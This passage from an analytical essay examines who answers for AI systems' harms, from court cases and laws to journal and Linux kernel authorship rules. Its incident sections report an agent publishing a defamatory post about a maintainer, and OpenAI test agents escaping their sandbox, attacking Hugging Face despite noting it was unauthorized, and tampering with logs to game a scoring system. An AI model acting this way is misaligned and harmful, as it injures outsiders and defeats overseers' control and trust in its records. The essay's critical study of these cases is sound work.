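The ruling clearly answers whether a company can disown what its chatbot tells customers. But this tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and lawyers noticed that it heard little argument. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, part of an email exchange among law academics, Daly (2024) points out that an employee, perhaps without legal training, represented the airline. Steve Hedley, who started the exchange, thought the decision analysed the problem only superficially.

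Another participant, Barry Allan, wondered whether the airline had in mind defamation cases in which courts held that Google wasn't responsible for search results that no human had touched. This reading is more sympathetic to the airline, but a search engine mostly links to what other people have published, while this chatbot gave customers information about the airline's own fares.

According to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), apparently nobody presented evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had designed it, so the tribunal had no reason to consider whether a supplier should bear some of the cost. The tribunal also said little about how much care is enough. Rivers found the airline careless mainly because its website contradicted itself. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that a rare wrong answer doesn't show negligence, and this decision wouldn't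 help a court much in judging that argument.

Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. Another company might have a stronger defence if it submitted terms telling customers not to trust its chatbot's answers, though a court might refuse to enforce such terms against a consumer.

### California's AB 316

California has since passed a law against the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, introduced as AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

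The defence was mostly hypothetical. In *AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found no sign that anyone had used it in California and doubted it would succeed. The Senate committee knew of no defendant anywhere who had won with it. Both committees cited Air Canada as their example of a company that had tried it.

Supporters of the bill wanted to rule out this defence before it became common. In a letter to the governor, a sponsor of the bill at the University of San Diego (2025) argued that AI has no bank account or liability insurance, so victims who could blame only the AI would have no way to recover their losses. The sponsor compared a company that blames its AI to the owner of a dangerous dog who blames the dog. The Assembly committee instead described AI systems as tools and "not responsible actors".

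Opponents feared that the bill would stop companies from presenting evidence about how their systems worked. The final text allows defendants to argue about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and whether someone else was at fault. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills, and the agent publishes a supplier's bank details. The company can't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that no careful company would have expected the agent to publish them.

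Those two arguments are close, because the behaviour of a machine that acts on its own is often hard to foresee. The Assembly committee's analysis described the bill as an attempt to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, but the Senate later amended the bill. So the law doesn't rule out the situation that worried Matthias, in which everyone takes reasonable care and the machine still causes harm. In a negligence case, the victim might then recover nothing.

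The committee also asked whether owners of a "rogue AI" would use a defence from employment law, where an employer may escape liability if an employee acted outside the scope of his duties. AB 316 gives courts a good reason to reject that defence for AI, since it would amount to saying that the system acted autonomously.

### The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union's approach better suits cases where nobody was careless. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, holds manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products. The 1985 directive it replaces did too, but the new one expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

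When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects introduced by later updates it controls. According to the directive's preamble, manufacturers who design products capable of unexpected behaviour remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is a fairly direct answer to Matthias's example of the rover whose learning led it into a hole, at least on who pays for the damage.

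Victims still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, which can be very hard when they can't see how the machine works. The directive therefore lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and a court must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. The man behind the shelf could use this rule to obtain the robot's logs and test results for his compensation claim. The three rescuers might also learn from those records why the robot reported the room clear.

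The directive wouldn't have helped Moffatt, because it covers death, injury and damage to property or data but not purely financial losses. A manufacturer may also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Victims with other kinds of claims must therefore rely mainly on national law.

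### How a jury divided fault between a driver and Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla blamed the driver rather than the machine. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system in Key Largo, Florida. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he bent to look for a phone he had dropped and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. He hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

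Angulo and Leon's estate sued Tesla. They argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features:

- software that would have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

In August 2025, jurors found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Reuters (2025) reported that they set compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the harm, at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jurors also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so the total it owed was about $243 million.

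The remaining $86.4 million in compensatory damages was McGee's share. He wasn't a defendant in the trial, and Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer whose defective product contributed to a crash owes the victims full compensation even if someone else also contributed, though it can then try to recover some of the money from that person. The manufacturer, not the victims, therefore bears the risk that a driver can't pay.

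The jury divided 100% of the blame without giving Autopilot any share. Participants in the experiments by Awad and colleagues gave the car its own blame score, but a court that finds a car defective makes its manufacturer pay. AB 316 wouldn't have affected Tesla's defence, because the law lets a company present evidence that another person was at fault. Blaming the user is probably the more useful defence for most companies, because it is more believable than blaming the machine and the user often did make a mistake. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the safety operator.

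Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argue in a supporting brief, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They add that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. Uber's engineers had a similar worry when they made their car wait before braking.

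These are serious objections to the claim about braking, but they are less convincing about the other two features. If the car had refused to run Autopilot on that road, McGee might not have felt safe enough to look for his phone. Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, reports that the plaintiffs told the appeals court in September that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety. If they are right, Tesla helped cause the inattention it blames on him.

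Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over the trial, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the appeal was still undecided that autumn. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to reverse the judgment or, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

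### Making the machine a legal person

In February 2017, the European Parliament's resolution on *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* asked the Commission to consider several ways to pay for harm caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. The Parliament suggested this only for the long run, and said that for now responsibility must lie with a human.

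The law already treats companies as persons, so they can own property, sign contracts and be sued. A robot with its own insurance and assets could be sued in the same way, without anyone having to believe that it had a mind or deserved human rights. The victim would not have to work out which of a dozen suppliers had made the mistake, or prove that anyone was careless.

Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, replied in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They accept that legislators could make robots legal persons, since legal personality is a collection of rights and duties that the law can grant in part. But they argue that people could use such robots to shield themselves from liability, and that the robots would be hard to hold to account for violating people's rights. They cite the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that collapsed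 in 1985 with large debts. English courts held that its member states weren't liable for them, because the council was a separate legal person.

Suppose a delivery company registers each of its robots as an electronic person with €10,000 in assets. One of them knocks down a cyclist, whose injuries cost €200,000. If the cyclist can sue only the robot, she has to bear €190,000 of that herself, while the company loses only the robot. If the company has to pay the rest, she is fully compensated, but the robot's legal personality adds little to what compulsory insurance or strict liability would provide.

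Supporters of electronic personhood could answer that limited liability also protects a company's shareholders, and most countries accept this because it encourages investment. But a cyclist hit by a robot has no chance to check its finances beforehand, as a creditor can before lending to a company. An electronic person's legal status might also protect the people around it from the questioning in court that a company's directors can face.

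Bryson, Diamantis and Grant have the better argument, at least while robots depend on people for everything they own. The Parliament changed its mind in a 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI, which said that AI systems didn't need legal personality. California's Senate committee also quoted a warning by the legal scholar Michael Duffy that making AI a legal person could let those who profit from it avoid liability.

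### Compensation and blame

Liability law supports the reply well that people can answer for a machine's part in the work. Moffatt received money without anyone having to show that a chatbot can be accountable. Nguyen and colleagues are right that nobody can sue an AI system, but in these cases a victim doesn't need to.

Blame is a separate matter, and most of the damages against Tesla in *Benavides* depend on it, because more than four-fifths are punitive. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punitive damages are for punishing wrongdoing, and that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The first point is right, but the second doesn't settle much. A company can contribute less to a crash than the driver and still have behaved badly, for instance by exaggerating what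 its product can do. But a 33 per cent share of the fault doesn't by itself show that the company deserved punishment. A court has to decide that by looking at what people at Tesla knew and chose to do.

These cases also concern outsiders, such as a customer or a bystander, who want a company to compensate them for a loss. They are less help to teammates who want an explanation. Rivers didn't need to find out why the chatbot invented a refund rule, and Air Canada didn't tell him. The employee who had to write to Moffatt about it may never have found out either.

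## Journals and the Linux kernel: machine contributors that may not sign

Moffatt needed a tribunal to establish who had to answer for Air Canada's chatbot. Scientific journals and software projects usually settle this in advance by requiring a person's name on any work they accept. Many now accept work that AI systems have partly or mostly produced, but they don't let the AI sign it.

### ChatGPT as an author

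OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks some researchers had listed it as an author. Tiffany Kung and her colleagues did so on a preprint about how well it answered questions from the US medical licensing exam. Siobhan O'Connor, a nursing researcher, named it as co-author of an editorial in *Nurse Education in Practice*. Kung's paper appeared in a journal in February 2023 without ChatGPT among its authors, and O'Connor's journal issued a correction removing it as co-author.

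The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, holds that an AI tool can't be an author because it "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". COPE adds that AI tools aren't legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. The American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* adopts this statement, which it dates to February 2023. *Authorship and AI Tools*, the policy of the mechanical engineering society ASME, also adopts it. The ASME policy requires authors to disclose which AI tool they used and how, and makes them fully responsible for the whole manuscript.

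Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which sets four conditions for authorship:

1. The person made a substantial contribution to the research.
2. They drafted the paper or revised it critically.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates any question about its accuracy or integrity.

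A language model can analyse data and draft text, so it may do enough of the work to count as an author. But the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors excluded chatbots from authorship in 2023 because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

COPE's argument that AI tools can't be authors because they aren't legal persons is weaker than its argument that they can't take responsibility for the work. A company can sign a licence agreement, but that doesn't make it an author. If legislators made AI systems legal persons, as the European Parliament once considered, a journal could still object that nobody can hold the AI responsible for an invented result.

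Authors who died before publication are a possible counterexample, since journals list them although they can no longer answer for anything. Their co-authors answer for them, as they could for an AI system. But the deceased authors did the work knowing that colleagues might challenge it, and DeBardeleben points out that this prospect doesn't influence an AI agent.

### A conference with AI authors

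James Zou of Stanford University and his colleagues took the opposite approach in October 2025 with Agents4Science, an online conference that required an AI system as first author of every paper and also used AI systems as reviewers. People could be co-authors in a supporting role, and the organisers asked them to disclose how much people and AI had each contributed to the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing. The conference accepted 48 papers from a few hundred submissions.

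The organisers wanted researchers to be open about what AI had done. This is reasonable, since researchers have a motive to play down the AI's part if it might count against the paper at journals. Readers also learn more from seeing the AI listed first than from a sentence in the methods section.

Agents4Science gave AI systems the authorship credit that journals deny them, but didn't make them accountable. A reader who suspected that a result was invented would still have to write to a human co-author, and the AI would lose nothing if the organisers withdrew the paper.

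### What a sign-off certifies

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and all Android phones. Contributors send proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who each look after part of the code. The maintainers send the changes they accept to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux.

Every patch to the Linux kernel must include a line that begins "Signed-off-by", followed by the contributor's name. By signing, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, which kernel developers introduced in 2004 after a company claimed that Linux contained code it owned. In outline, they certify one of three things: they wrote at least part of the patch and may release it under the kernel's licence, it is based on earlier work whose licence allows this, or they are passing on, unchanged, a patch that someone else has certified. The certificate covers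 the right to submit the code, not its quality, so a contributor can truthfully sign a patch that crashes the computer.

The debate about AI in the kernel took off in mid-2025. Jonathan Corbet (2025), who maintains the kernel's documentation and reports on its development for the news site LWN, traces it to a talk by Sasha Levin, who had used a language model to generate a patch. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), maintainers agreed at their annual summit in 2025 that a human must be accountable for every patch, that contributors should disclose their tools, and that purely machine-generated submissions were not welcome. Levin offered to write the policy down but didn't commit to enforcing it.

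Torvalds merged the resulting document, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, on 10 February 2026, according to the file's *History log*. Its central rule is that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits an AI-assisted patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign off and take full responsibility. These duties go well beyond the certificate itself.

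A later version gives AI assistants duties of their own. An assistant that finds a bug must normally try to reproduce it, write a fix and test the fix. It must then state what it could not do, a kind of signal that Klein and colleagues' Basic Compact also requires. It must leave the result for a person to review, since it "must never send anything itself". A person must take responsibility for the explanation, even though the machine supplies much of it.

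### Recording the machine's help

The first version of *AI Coding Assistants* also asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and the model version. They could list specialised code-analysis programs too, but not basic tools such as compilers and text editors. The tag therefore put a language model between an ordinary tool and a contributor.

Maintainers soon disagreed about the tag. In July, Christian Brauner's *Simplify attribution* (2026) proposed that contributors stop naming models, because naming them gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies". Under a later version of *AI Coding Assistants*, contributors wrote only "LLM", for large language model. Brauner's complaint shows that the tag had credited the company that sold the model, although the contributor took full responsibility for the code.

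Many people ignored the rule. Corbet wrote in July that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags from patches before applying them. Another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to abolish the requirement, partly because not everyone followed it. "Then let's move to get people to follow it," Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied on the mailing list. Others in the discussion said they needed to know about AI use because it affected how they reviewed a patch. A separate proposed patch on the list included a warning to contributors that leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work".

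LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports LWN's count for version 7.3 of the kernel, in which 1,884 of 18,533 changes, or about 10 per cent, carried the tag disclosing AI use. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90 per cent of contributors used language models. These figures don't show how often contributors broke the rule, because the first counts changes and the second is a guess about people, who needn't use AI for every patch. But LWN thought the true share of AI-assisted changes was much higher than 10 per cent. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet for fear of a backlash.

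At their summit in Prague on 8 October 2026, the maintainers agreed to drop the tag. Even Kroah-Hartman now supported this, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*. By early November, the tag was gone from the kernel's online documentation, but the rule about who may sign had not changed. Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, and at the summit they suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. The information would then no longer be part of the permanent record of each change.

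LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, warns that if serious defects turn up, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. The worry is fair, because the sign-off will still identify a person to ask but won't help anyone find other patches with the same kind of error. The post also claims that companies could escape the kernel's licence, because US copyright doesn't protect AI-generated text and nobody would know which parts people had written. That goes too far, since people wrote most of the kernel before these tools existed.

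Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, wanted a different disclosure rule to replace the tag. He argued that a policy tells contributors what the project expects and is useful even if some of them cheat. Torvalds answered sarcastically that the project might as well ban compilers, since anyone who can't write the kernel in assembly language clearly doesn't understand what the machine is doing. He expects people to understand what they submit.

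Torvalds is right that competence matters more than the choice of tool, but the comparison of AI to compilers is weak. Programmers seldom read what a compiler produces, because it translates their instructions in a well-understood way. The kernel's rule requires a person to review everything an AI generates, which would make little sense if maintainers could rely on AI as they rely on a compiler.

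### Contribution, credit and accountability

These institutions treat contribution, credit and accountability as separate matters. All of them allow an AI system to contribute, and they agree on who has to answer for its work, but they differ on how to acknowledge it.

| Institution | Where the AI's work is acknowledged | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Journals that follow COPE | In the methods or a similar section | The human authors |
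| Agents4Science | First in the list of authors | The human co-authors |
| Linux kernel, February 2026 | In a tag that names the model | The person who signs off |
| Linux kernel, November 2026 | In the cover letter, if anywhere | The person who signs off |

The separation between doing the work and being named as an author is older than AI. A technician who runs a laboratory's equipment may appear only in a paper's acknowledgements, and a ghostwriter may not appear at all. Some senior researchers have accepted authorship of papers they hardly worked on. Editors wrote their authorship rules partly to stop this, by requiring anyone who takes credit to have done some of the work and be prepared to defend it.

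The rules make accountability a condition of being an author or signing a patch, not of belonging to the team. A technician who isn't an author of a laboratory's paper is still part of its team. Shneiderman could cite the rules in support of his view that computers are never accountable, but they don't settle whether computers can be teammates.

The critic can reply that the technician is still accountable to her colleagues, who can ask her why a reading looks wrong and tell her off if she was careless. This is a good reply, because journals and the kernel project mostly care about who answers to readers, editors and maintainers. Their rules are good evidence that an institution can use a machine's work without holding the machine to account, but they don't settle what the machine's closest colleagues may demand of it.

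### Signing work that one cannot check

Someone who signs work they didn't do may still satisfy the rule. Maintainers add their own sign-off to other people's patches when they pass them on. But they can rely on the original author's certificate, which an AI can't give. A person who submits AI-generated code may be unable to tell whether the model has reproduced somebody else's code from its training data, and so signs with less knowledge of the code's origin than a maintainer has.

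The signature also identifies someone who can explain the work. Suppose a reviewer asks why a patch releases a lock before it finishes reading a file. A contributor who understands the code can defend the choice or admit the mistake, but one who doesn't can only ask the AI and pass on its answer. The project then has someone to blame, but the reviewer gets no explanation beyond what the AI could have given directly.

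Signing can still encourage care, because people who submit bad patches lose the maintainers' trust. At the summit, Torvalds advised giving low priority to patches from people who don't know the kernel or how to use the tools. The threat of losing trust works best on regular contributors. Version 7.3 had nearly 800 first-time contributors, who had little standing in the project to lose and may never have planned to return.

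Torvalds's work shows how far a competent person can answer for AI-generated code. In October 2026, he posted a series of patches that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written under his direction. Claude Code had also written the tests and reviewed the code, while he ran the benchmarks. Reviewers then found a race condition, an error that depends on the order of simultaneous operations, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Torvalds handed further development to a colleague who had worked on the same problem. If he could miss such an error, a less experienced contributor's signature is hardly a guarantee that code is correct. The system still worked because other people checked the patches before they reached the main version of the kernel.

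LinuxStans also reports that in the same month, Torvalds used AI tools to understand a reported bug in code that he found too obscure to follow. A test program confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013. AI can therefore also make a person better able to answer for code, if they have some way to test its output.

Maintainers have little time for such checks. Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* reports 19,671 changes in the period when Torvalds accepts new work for that version, up from the usual 13,000 to 14,000 or fewer. It attributes much of the growth to AI and describes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed".

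Scientists also sign papers they haven't read properly. In 2024, the journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* published a paper on battery materials whose introduction began, "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Neither its several authors nor the reviewers had removed the sentence, which plainly came from a chatbot. The journal later retracted the paper. Its authorship rule identified the people at fault, but had not ensured that they read the introduction before publication.

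It is usually fair to blame people who sign carelessly, since they could have declined to submit the work, but this is less clear for employees. Corbet noted in 2025 that companies were pushing their developers to use AI tools. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* warns that review can become nominal when it is too rushed to give the developer real control. A programmer whose manager expects 20 AI-written patches a week can sign all of them and meet the letter of the kernel's rule. If she has time to understand only five, her manager should share responsibility for the other 15, but the rule doesn't require the manager's name on any of them.

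## AI agents that caused harm in 2026 and who answered for them

The kernel's rule about signatures works because a contributor has a name and some standing to lose. In February 2026, an AI agent whose owner nobody could find offered code to another open-source project, then publicly attacked the volunteer who turned it down. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Comparing the two incidents helps separate the problems caused by a missing owner from those that remain when the owner is known.

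### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. His *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* explains that the project had received so many poor AI-written contributions that it began to require a human who could show that they understood the code. An AI agent with an account called MJ Rathbun then proposed a change. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. A blog entry of the same title by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the change was a minor speed improvement, in answer to a request that the maintainers had marked as suitable for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the proposal, which he considered routine.

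The agent searched for information about Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. The post accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as facts. The agent linked to the post from the discussion of the rejected code. After Shambaugh and other developers objected, it published an apology that began, "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer". The agent proposed the code, published the attack and apologized within 59 hours of continuous activity. The attack stayed online, and the agent kept offering code to other projects.

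Shambaugh could see what the agent had done but not who was running it. Anyone can start an OpenClaw agent without registering, and no company could switch this one off. He publicly asked the owner to get in touch, adding that he wasn't upset and that they could stay anonymous.

### What the operator explained

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously in a statement, which Shambaugh published. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs and to write a blog about its work, and otherwise sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After hearing about the angry reaction, the operator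 had written to the agent only "you should act more professional". According to The Decoder, the operator also apologised to Shambaugh, who thought the apology half-hearted.

If the operator's explanation is true, the main failure was that the operator gave an agent a public blog and told it not to ask before posting. But the operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack, and nobody could check the rest of the statement. One line reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably because the operator left out a "not". The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so none of those companies could see everything the agent was doing.

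404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* pointed out that the public evidence couldn't establish whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. Shambaugh later estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that there was no agent. He based these estimates partly on the agent's regular activity day and night and how quickly it produced long posts.

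Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it stopped posting on GitHub, the site where the project develops its code. He had found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. As far as anyone knows, the operator lost only the experiment. The promise of anonymity probably made the explanation possible, since someone who expected a lawsuit might have deleted the agent and said nothing. But it also removed most chances of a sanction.

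On 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article on the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. When he objected, the site retracted the article, its editor-in-chief apologised and the reporter took responsibility. The site then dismissed the reporter, according to Daring Fireball's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Benj Edwards* (2026). By contrast, the other person who had let AI publish falsehoods about Shambaugh did not even have to give a name.

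Shambaugh saw the site's public response as an example of accountability working, because its readers knew whom to be unhappy with and could press the site to win back their trust. He wants rules that let people trace an agent to its operator, make the operator liable and require online platforms to enforce both.

### What the agent's own statements were worth

The agent's apology acknowledged that it had broken the project's code of conduct, which is what a maintainer would want from a human contributor. But according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it was unclear whether the agent or its operator wrote the apology. Even if the agent did, leaving the attack online made the apology less convincing.

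In a later comment, the agent disputed that its operator was responsible. It argued that a boss can correct or dismiss a human subordinate, whereas an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. This is wrong, because an operator can switch an agent off. The agent also argued that a boss who objects only after the misconduct is less responsible than one who urged restraint beforehand, which seems backwards. It also claimed to have deployed itself. Shambaugh calls the whole comment confused.

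The comment did contain one useful detail, that the operator did not tell the agent to stop arguing with maintainers until after the attack, which is consistent with the operator's statement. An agent can therefore help an inquiry as a log can, by supplying details for people to check. This agent's opinion about who was responsible added nothing, and accepting it would have excused the only person who could have prevented the attack.

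### Whether accountability was unachievable

Nguyen and colleagues tried out their list of 20 conditions on this case. Of the 27 people they had interviewed for the list, 13 had technical jobs, seven worked in law and seven studied or managed AI's effects on people and organisations. The researchers turned each condition into a question, such as whether anyone can trace the harm to a particular person or decision, whether human oversight can keep up with the system, and whether the person formally responsible has the power to intervene.

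They answered the questions using OpenClaw's documentation, Shambaugh's account and an independent security analysis, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. They found no sign of people deferring to the AI's judgement, people claiming the system was too complex to govern, or commercial pressure to neglect accountability.

They were particularly interested in the agent's human-sounding identity. People who blame a machine usually know there is a human behind it and can be reminded of this. Here the agent was the only party anyone could see, so observers had nobody else to blame. Its identity came from OpenClaw's default settings, which encourage agents to become "someone", rather than from an operator trying to deceive people. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Most of these appeared where people had linked directly to its blog.

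The total of 17 makes the case look more hopeless than it was. At least four of the conditions would apply to almost any system built on a language model: it isn't a legal person, it isn't a natural person, it can't understand consequences as a person does, and nobody can fully explain its output. A bank's chatbot would meet all four even if the bank handled complaints well. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that they may have found so many conditions because they chose such an autonomous system.

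Some of their answers are open to question. They cite the agent's continued offers of code after its apology as evidence that it couldn't learn from consequences, but offering code wasn't the offence, and Shambaugh reports no further attacks. They also say that the agent went from proposing code to publishing the attack too quickly for any oversight. That was true only because the operator had told it not to ask. If it had needed permission to publish, a person could have taken as long as they liked to read the post.

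They claim that no effort can produce accountability under an arrangement like this one, but they place the conditions on a continuum of difficulty. At one end, existing measures are enough, as when a company names the person responsible for a system. Most conditions fall in the middle, where accountability would require new rules or different incentives that powerful companies may resist. At the far end, accountability is impossible in principle because nothing in the arrangement has the capacities it requires. They place making an AI system experience punishment or remorse at this end.

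If GitHub had required a person to prove their identity before an agent could open an account, and had agreed to disclose that identity to a court, Shambaugh could have started legal proceedings in the first week. If the case fell under California's law against blaming an AI system for acting autonomously, there would have been a defendant to apply it to. The operator who configured the agent could also have feared a penalty, which the agent could not. Knowing in advance that they could be identified would have given the operator a good reason to read a blog post before the agent published it.

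Nguyen and colleagues could reply that this requirement changes the arrangement, so accountability was still unachievable under the old one. They would be right, but their claim would then be much weaker than it sounds, because any effort that succeeded would count as changing the arrangement. Their point about the machine still holds, since no register of operators would enable an agent to experience punishment. They say that in such cases governance can only "relocate or contain" accountability, for instance by making a human liable regardless of fault. Relocating it to the operator would have given Shambaugh most of what he needed, because somebody was to blame for the attack but nobody could find them.

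Identification would be hard to enforce. Hundreds of thousands of personal computers already have the software, and someone who wants an agent to harass people could give a false name or avoid sites that check. It would also have a cost, because many people contribute to open-source projects under pseudonyms, and a site that checks only the owners of agents must first be able to tell which accounts belong to agents. But the operator in this case seems to have been careless and not determined to hide, and a rule that catches careless people would still prevent a lot of harm. (Records that connect an agent to a responsible person are among the proposals for accountable delegation.)

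The case also bears on whether the agent could have belonged to the project. It did some of what contributors do, and it complained that Shambaugh had judged it by what it was and not by its code. Projects accept pseudonymous human contributors, who might be just as hard to find, but those people build their reputations over years and lose them by behaving badly. Shambaugh describes the agent as editable and endlessly duplicable, so its operator could have started again the next day under another name. A maintainer can fairly ask for a responsible human in those circumstances, even if other teams can do without one.

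### OpenAI and the breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The dates are in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

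| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service, then repairs the service and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
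| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical report |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and outside reviewers publish theirs |

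For several days, Hugging Face, much like Shambaugh, did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its agents five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and MJ Rathbun's operator came forward six days after the attack on Shambaugh. In both cases, the owner revealed the connection. A famous company is easy to question, but only once people know its agents were involved, and on 17 July even OpenAI thought it might be one of the victims.

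### Who explained the breach

OpenAI's explanation was much fuller than the anonymous operator's. The company published a 37-page report, gave a presentation at a security conference and admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also said a team had noticed the warning signs in late May, but that their significance was "not apparent to the leaders" who dealt with the incident on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

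A victim would probably want to know more about those weeks, including whom the team told in May and what that person decided. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the processes involved. Forlini notes that its report also omits the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents, and that the company didn't respond to her question about this. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the report contains none of the employees' reasoning. This is a fair complaint, because the agents' written reasoning is much easier to examine than the thinking of the people in charge of them.

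In its written reasoning, one agent noted that the group was attacking an outside company and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but considered the goal a reason to continue. A human employee who wrote that would have a hard time claiming not to have known better. It is less clear what it proves about the agent, which may have recognised the rule in words without understanding why it matters. The written reasoning was useful to investigators because they didn't have to rely on an explanation that the agent composed afterwards.

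However, they couldn't take every record at face value. The outside reviewers told Forlini that the agents had made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions so that an automated scoring system would mark their tasks as properly solved. Proposals to make machines answerable often depend on logs, but a log that the agent can alter is not an independent record of what it did.

The agents also worked together in ways that resemble a team. Forlini reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged 70,000 messages, and that some 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work, and one often assigned tasks to others. When an agent asked the rest to wait, they generally did, but another got no answer to its requests to pause and could do little more than complain. If a team is just a group pursuing a shared goal through interdependent roles, these agents formed one with hardly any accountability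 among its members. This is some evidence against the premise that teammates must be accountable, though a critic could reply that the agents were only programs reading each other's notes, not a team.

### Who judged OpenAI, and what followed

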